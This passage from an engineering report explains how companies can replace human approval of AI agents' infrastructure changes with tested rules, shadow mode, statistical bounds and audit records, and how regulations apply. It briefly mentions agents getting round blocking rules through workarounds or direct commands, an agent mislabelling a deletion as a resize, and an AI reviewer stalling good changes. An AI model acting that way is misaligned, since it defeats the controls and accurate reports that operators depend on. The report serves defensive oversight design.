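| Loss of production data | Cutting the customer database from 500 to 200 gigabytes | Rule that blocks the plan | Designs a safe migration and approves it |
| Switch to another database | Pointing the shop at `customers_small` | Block until a program has compared the records, then canary release | Approves the switch |
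| Wider access | Opening a database to the internet | Refusal by default | A security engineer approves any exception |
| Changes to the controls | Editing a rule, label or exception | Agents may only propose; invented plans test the result | Someone outside the requesting team approves |
| Anything else | A command that no rule covers | Refusal | An engineer decides, and may add a class |

A human still reviews the storage edit. A rule can prevent the data loss, but the company also wants cheaper storage, so an engineer has to plan how to build a smaller database, copy the records into it, compare both databases and keep the old one for a while.

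The pipeline should classify each change using the plan and the company's inventory. An agent would probably describe the storage edit as a routine resize, and only the word "delete" in the plan puts it in the right row. If a change fits two rows, the stricter one should apply.

Most public accounts of replacing human approval are about application code. Rewind always requires a person to approve infrastructure changes and anything that affects passwords, encryption or the rules about who may approve. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that an AI reviewer approves over 19% of the software company's pull requests without a human reviewer. But it adds that most of Intercom's largest outages had nothing to do with changes to product code, and that some were infrastructure failures. The table is therefore based more on the reasoning in earlier sections than on results from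 anyone who has used it.

### The Kiro team's triage agent

One team at Amazon lets an AI agent do much of the reading in its operations work but make few of the changes. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, a coding agent, uses Kiro to investigate alarms. Amazon sells Kiro, and the post promotes it.

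When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts a Kiro session with read-only access to the team's cloud accounts. The agent searches logs, rules out possible causes and posts a diagnosis, linking each claim to the query behind it. For ambiguous cases, it asks models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted its diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The on-call engineer read it and decided what to do.

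The agent handles about 250 investigations a month, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. For the other calls, the team sets a separate rule for each kind of action. Only a person may mark a ticket as resolved. The agent has also begun drafting repairs, which a person must review.

This is a good example of dividing a job by how reversible each part is, because a wrong diagnosis does no damage until someone acts on it. It provides little evidence about whether an agent could approve infrastructure changes, since the team automated the investigation and left the decision to people.

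### Running the rules in shadow mode

Once a rule passes its tests on invented plans, the company can run it in shadow mode. The rule receives every real change and records what it would have decided, while people go on making the actual decisions. Over 5,000 changes, the result might be:

| | Rule would allow | Rule would block |
|---|---|---|
| People approved | 4,750 | 150 |
| People rejected | 20 | 80 |

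The rule made the same decision as human reviewers on 96.6% of the 5,000 changes. A program that approved everything would have matched them on 98%, because they rejected only 100. Counting each type of disagreement is more useful than the overall agreement rate. The rule blocked 80 of the 100 changes that reviewers rejected, but it also blocked 150 that they approved. An engineer should read all 170 disagreements, which takes about 28 hours at ten minutes each. Some of the 150 may turn out to be harmful changes that the reviewers missed, and some of the 20 rejections that the rule missed may have been matters of taste.

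Rewind ran its AI reviewer in shadow mode for a week, across more than 400 code repositories, and required 90% agreement before it went live. During that week and the first live week, people agreed with about 99% of the AI approvals they also reviewed. North describes these figures as directional because the sample was small. If Rewind's reviewers reject only 2% of changes, they would have agreed with about 98% of approvals made at random.

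A company can also replay old changes instead of waiting for new ones. Before building its reviewer, Rewind ran a simulated version on about 3,000 past pull requests, mainly to estimate the reviewer's cost and approval rate. At a 2% rejection rate, a sample that size would include about 60 rejections. But old changes may differ from the ones agents submit now, so a replay works best as a first test.

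In shadow mode, a rule never blocks anything, so an agent has no reason to look for a way around it, and the `customers_small` workaround might not appear until the company enforces the rule. During shadow mode, the company should hide the rule's result from reviewers until they have decided, or they may copy it.

### How many clean changes are enough

If a fraction p of changes cause harm, and the changes are independent, the chance that n of them all turn out well is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

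(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. So 300 changes without a failure support a claim that fewer than 1% cause harm, and 3,000 support a claim that fewer than 0.1% do. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so one failure in 300 changes only supports a claim that the rate is below about 1.6%.

Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and had to revert none of them. That result alone suggests a revert rate below about 3%. Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. Those two rates compare who wrote the code, not who approved it, so they don't measure whether AI approval is safer.

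A control can also have a clean record because none of the changes were harmful. If 0.5% of changes are harmful, as in the earlier example, there is a 22% chance that 300 changes in a row would all be harmless, even with no control. To find out whether a control works, the company needs to test it on harmful changes, which makes the collected rejections very useful. If the control stops all 100, its miss rate is probably below 3%. But if the 100 are split evenly among ten classes, a control that stops all ten in a class could still miss as many as 26% of harmful changes in that class in the long run.

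The changes also have to be independent. An agent that applies the same version update to 300 services has run closer to one test than 300. A change counts as clean only after any harm has had time to appear. For a deleted archive, that could mean waiting until the finance team next needs it.

Rare changes take too long to produce enough evidence. A company that deletes one retired production database a week would need almost six years to reach 300 deletions. It should keep requiring a person to approve them, however well the agent has done so far.

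### Enforcing one class, then widening

A control can block changes, approve them, or both. Switching on blocking first is safer, while people still approve whatever gets through. If that goes well, the company can let the control approve one class of change by itself. Restarts of single web servers are a sensible choice because they are frequent and easy to reverse.

Before relying on an automated control, a team should test it with a change it must block. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI Agent Governance*, did this with GitHub's documented recipe for merging software updates automatically. He set up a repository with one check, which always failed but was not required, and the recipe merged the update in two seconds. After he marked the check as required, the same command waited. GitHub's documentation advises requiring checks, but Mikhalev points out that no check is required by default.

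Meta's conditions for widening automated approval are more detailed than most. Its agents work from runbooks, each a set of prepared instructions for one type of code change. According to Adams and colleagues, a runbook can skip human review only if its changes have caused no production incidents in 60 days, with few reverts, few rejections and a minimum number of released changes. Meta also caps how many changes each runbook may release in a day, starting at around ten and rising to as many as 2,000 for runbooks with a good record. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents.

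Meta has since relaxed its risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, although they compared time periods rather than running an experiment.

An infrastructure team could tie its caps to the 3/n formula. After 300 clean restarts, the failure rate could still be 1%, so a cap of ten restarts a day would limit expected failures to one every ten days. After 3,000 clean restarts, the team could allow 100 a day with the same expected number of failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a similar method for driverless cars, which links each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of failure-free driving over a limited period ahead, so that the risk stays small while the evidence builds up.

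The team should also decide in advance what will send a class of changes back to human approval. This might be two failures in a month for restarts, while one lost database should be enough for deletions.

### Why a new model may restart the count

The 3,000 clean changes came from an agent running on a particular model with particular tools. If the company replaces the model, the new one may make mistakes the old one never made. A new tool can matter as much, because it may let the agent do things it could not do before.

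Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that data from an old system often describe a changed one poorly, and that uncertainty about the effect of the change may outweigh the information in the old data. Simply pooling old and new results makes the combined estimate look more certain than it is.

Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful, but reusing it requires an assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a method for driverless cars that move to new driving conditions. It combines the earlier record with a stated degree of confidence that the new conditions are no worse. The old evidence helps, but beyond some point more of it adds little. The method does not yet cover changes to the software itself, which is the case that matters here.

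When the company changes models, its tests of written rules remain valid, because a rule gives the same result for the same plan whichever model proposed it. The company does have to measure again how often the agent proposes harmful changes and, if it uses an AI reviewer, how often that reviewer misses them. It can run the collected rejections through a new reviewer in an afternoon. For a new agent, it can lower the daily caps and let them rise again.

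Frequent model upgrades limit how tight a bound a company can claim. If a class has 30 changes a day and the company switches models every 60 days, each model handles 1,800 changes, enough for a bound of about 0.17% but not 0.1%. A provider might also update a model without changing its name, so it is worth fixing the exact version where the provider allows it. North lists thirteen ways Rewind's system could fail, including a model upgrade that makes the reviewer worse.

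### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A written rule can't protect the unlabelled invoicing server until someone records what the server does. Asking engineers to write down everything they know rarely works, because they don't think of a relevant fact until they see a change that conflicts with it. It is easier to ask them for the reason each time they reject a change. If an engineer answers, "We still need this server for invoicing," the team can add that to the inventory, and a rule can then block any change that would switch the server off.

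Rewind had an AI model scan each repository for dangerous areas, such as code that keeps customers' data separate, and propose a list of places that always need a human reviewer. People checked each list and added what the model had missed. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes how Customer.io, a marketing software company, turned its reviewers' habits into decision rules. Changes that exceed the rules' thresholds go to a person.

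Documentation goes out of date, and agents can spread an old mistake quickly. The Kiro team keeps 107 playbooks for different kinds of alarm and stores engineers' corrections for use in every later session. Somarouthu reports that one outdated line in a document misled the agents. Another time, the program that saves corrections accepted whatever text was waiting and corrupted the store. Agents now draft new playbooks after unusual incidents, and engineers review them. Each playbook and inventory entry needs an owner and a date for its next review.

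### Exceptions and workarounds

Strict rules need exceptions, and people forget to remove them. For example, an engineer might let an agent delete a retired database called `orders_2019` by exempting every name that begins with `orders_`. If somebody creates `orders_live` six months later, the exception lets the agent delete that too.

An expiry date prevents most of this. A company that grants three exceptions a week and never ends them will have about 156 after a year. If each one ends after 90 days, it will have about 39 at any time, which one person could read in a morning. When Rewind tells its AI reviewer to ignore a type of finding, the instruction expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) recommends recording who approved an exception and under which version of the policy. GitLab sells software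 for this, but a shared file would also work.

False alarms create a different problem. If a rule wrongly blocks 1% of 600 daily changes, it stops six harmless changes a day. Engineers with deadlines will look for a way around the rule, perhaps by changing a label or typing the command directly. Agents may do the same. The company can detect direct commands by comparing the cloud provider's log with the pipeline's list of approved changes. A growing number of changes with no matching approval suggests that the rule is too strict or too slow.

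Even a correct rule can become a nuisance. Mikhalev, who maintains more than a hundred repositories with his agents, notes that a required check has to match the exact name of a job, so renaming the job stops every merge in that repository until somebody edits the rule. He instead has the merging program start only when the check finishes.

At Rewind, a second AI reviewer held up good changes by posting standard messages saying it could not review them, so the company made the reviewer's findings advisory. Engineers can mark an unhelpful comment with a thumbs-down, and a manager spends about half an hour a week deciding which complaints are fair. That decision should stay with a person, because engineers may also dislike a correct warning.

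### Systems that cannot produce a plan

Older systems often have no equivalent of Terraform's plan. An engineer may configure a firewall by typing commands, or run a mainframe job whose effects appear only afterwards.

Sometimes a company can build a preview of a change's effects. Many databases can run a deletion inside a transaction, a group of commands that takes effect only at the end. A program can count the rows it would remove, cancel the transaction and refuse the change if the number is too high. Some network equipment can apply new settings provisionally. Juniper's routers, for example, can restore the old settings after ten minutes unless someone confirms the new ones, even if the change has cut off the engineer's access.

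If no preview is possible, the company can put a small program in front of the system that offers only a few safe operations, such as adding an address to a firewall's block list. The agent can use that program but not the command line, and people handle everything else. For a system that changes twice a month, automating the approval would hardly be worth the work.

### Reviewers who lose practice

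Once automated controls replace the approval step, people see only the difficult cases. If the controls refer 12 of the 600 daily changes to the 17 reviewers, each would get fewer than one a day. Most reviewers would soon have other jobs, and the few who remained would have to judge the hardest changes without the routine reviews from which they learned what the systems normally look like.

In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, slides for a 2026 conference of reliability engineers, Budichenko claims that over-reliance on AI has weakened senior engineers' skills and that junior engineers never learned to work by hand. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it fits the way the work is changing. On the Kiro team, the on-call engineer used to start investigating at 2:33 and now reads a finished investigation at 2:46. Someone who has carried out hundreds of investigations can probably tell when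 a diagnosis looks wrong, but it is less clear how a new engineer would learn to do so.

One remedy is to keep some human review. Each week, every engineer could judge ten automatically approved changes before seeing the control's verdict. This would take 100 minutes and also provide a new comparison between people and the control. New engineers could investigate some daytime alarms themselves, then compare their answers with the agent's.

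The company can also slip invented dangerous plans into the review queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, as long as the pipeline can't apply them. One person's results will be imprecise, since a reviewer who catches 15 out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from 53% to 89%. But a team that catches fewer each quarter is losing either skill or attention, and the company should find out before it depends on the team in an outage.

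### Keeping records for auditors

An auditor who visits a year later has to be able to reconstruct each decision. For an automatic approval, the record might look like this:

```
change:       restart web-14
class:        easy to undo, few users affected
requested by: agent "cost-saver", on behalf of the on-call engineer
agent model:  exact version
plan:         stored copy and its fingerprint
rules:        version 41, approved by the head of platform
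exception:    none
decision:     allowed at 14:05:02
result:       healthy after 10 minutes
```

The line about the rules replaces a reviewer's signature because it identifies a person who accepted responsibility for the decision in advance. The company should also record refusals, or it can't show that the control ever blocked a change.

Many software companies first face the question of replacing human approval in a SOC 2 audit, which produces an independent report on their controls that business customers ask for. SOC 2 is not a law, and the auditor tests controls that the company itself describes. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a compliance company's forum, RK asks whether anyone has passed such an audit without human approvers, and how to stop automated compliance tests from flagging every automatic merge as a failure.

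Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding its system, and Rewind gave its compliance staff an early list showing which part of the system satisfies each control. An AI reviewer may approve a change that an agent wrote, but a person must merge it and becomes accountable for it. Rewind's *Continuous Code Auditing for SOC 2 Compliance* describes a program that Rewind developed with its auditor to search for and log urgent repairs that had fewer reviews than usual.

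### What the law and the card industry require

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of companies with securities registered in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test those controls. The controls cover changes to systems that affect the accounts, such as the database behind the company's ledger, but not changes to every server. The act doesn't prescribe code review. Separation of duties comes from the control frameworks that companies use to comply, and auditors usually test it by checking who approved each change in a sample. Microsoft's *SOX Change Management Testing Agent*, a product for internal auditors, extracts the tester's name, the approver's name and the dates from each ticket.

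An automated approval can in principle satisfy Sarbanes-Oxley if the company defines the rule as the control and can prove that neither the agent nor the person directing it can change the rule, but the auditor still has to accept this. Under US auditing standards, auditors can reuse earlier tests of an automated control if it has not changed and the controls around it still work, so each edit to a rule may require more testing. Meta avoids the question by excluding code covered by the act from its automatic approvals. GitLab (2026), which sells approval software, says its policies can stop both an agent and the developer who prompted it from merging their own work without a designated approver.

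The payment card standard, PCI DSS, applies to shops, banks and service providers that handle card data or could affect its security, and card companies enforce it through contracts. Each production change needs a documented reason, an assessment of its effect on security, testing, a way to reverse it and approval by "authorized parties". An assessor will probably expect these to be people, though a manager's standing approval for a narrow class of changes might be acceptable. Code review can be automated, but a manual reviewer can't be the code's author. Companies can also meet many of the standard's requirements with their own method if they document the risks and an assessor tests the method.

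The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms in the EU. Firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their systems. Detailed rules under the act require those who approve changes to be independent of those who request and carry them out. Firms must also reassess emergency changes afterwards. The rules require independent functions within the firm but don't require a person to approve every change, so an automated approval could qualify if a separate team owns the approval rules. A team that both ran the agents and wrote the rules for approving their work would have trouble showing independence.

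The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. That class includes an agent used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, but probably not one that manages an online shop's servers. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* explains that high-risk systems must keep records under Article 12 and that, under Article 14, qualified people must be able to understand the system, intervene and halt it. The act does not generally require someone to approve each action, so a company could use automatic approvals. But a policy engine can't provide the required oversight by itself, and neither can an engineer who has the authority to stop the agent but no longer understands what it is doing.

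TechTarget's starting date for these duties, 2 August 2026, is out of date. The EU has moved it to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
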